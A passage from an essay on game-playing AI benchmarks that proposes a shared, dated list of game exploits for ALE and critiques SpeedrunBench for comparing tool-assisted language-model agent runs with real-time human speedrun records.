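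A shared, dated list of exploits for each game, with code to detect them, would be more practical. The Farama Foundation could publish one with ALE, since it already controls which copies of a game the software accepts. Each new entry could invalidate old glitchless scores, so researchers would have to say which edition they used and keep their input logs for rechecking.

No major Atari benchmark seems to publish two such columns. The nearest thing is *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026), which compares language-model agents' times on nine games with human speedrunning records. *SpeedrunBench* mentions that speedrunners compete with or without glitches, but its main ranking gives each agent a single figure, the agent's average time as a percentage of the records.

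That figure mixes categories that speedrunners keep apart. The human record cited for Mario Kart 64 comes from a category labeled "skips". In two of the three settings, agents edit a complete list of inputs frame by frame instead of playing live, and can replay it 200 times or more. Speedrunners would call the result a tool-assisted run, yet the benchmark compares it with records that people set in real time.

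Fujinuma and colleagues show how counting frames can add to a pass/fail score. In live play, three agents reached the first badge in Pokémon, so all three would get the same pass/fail score. But they needed about 160,000, 283,000 and 477,000 frames, compared with roughly 40,000 for the human record.
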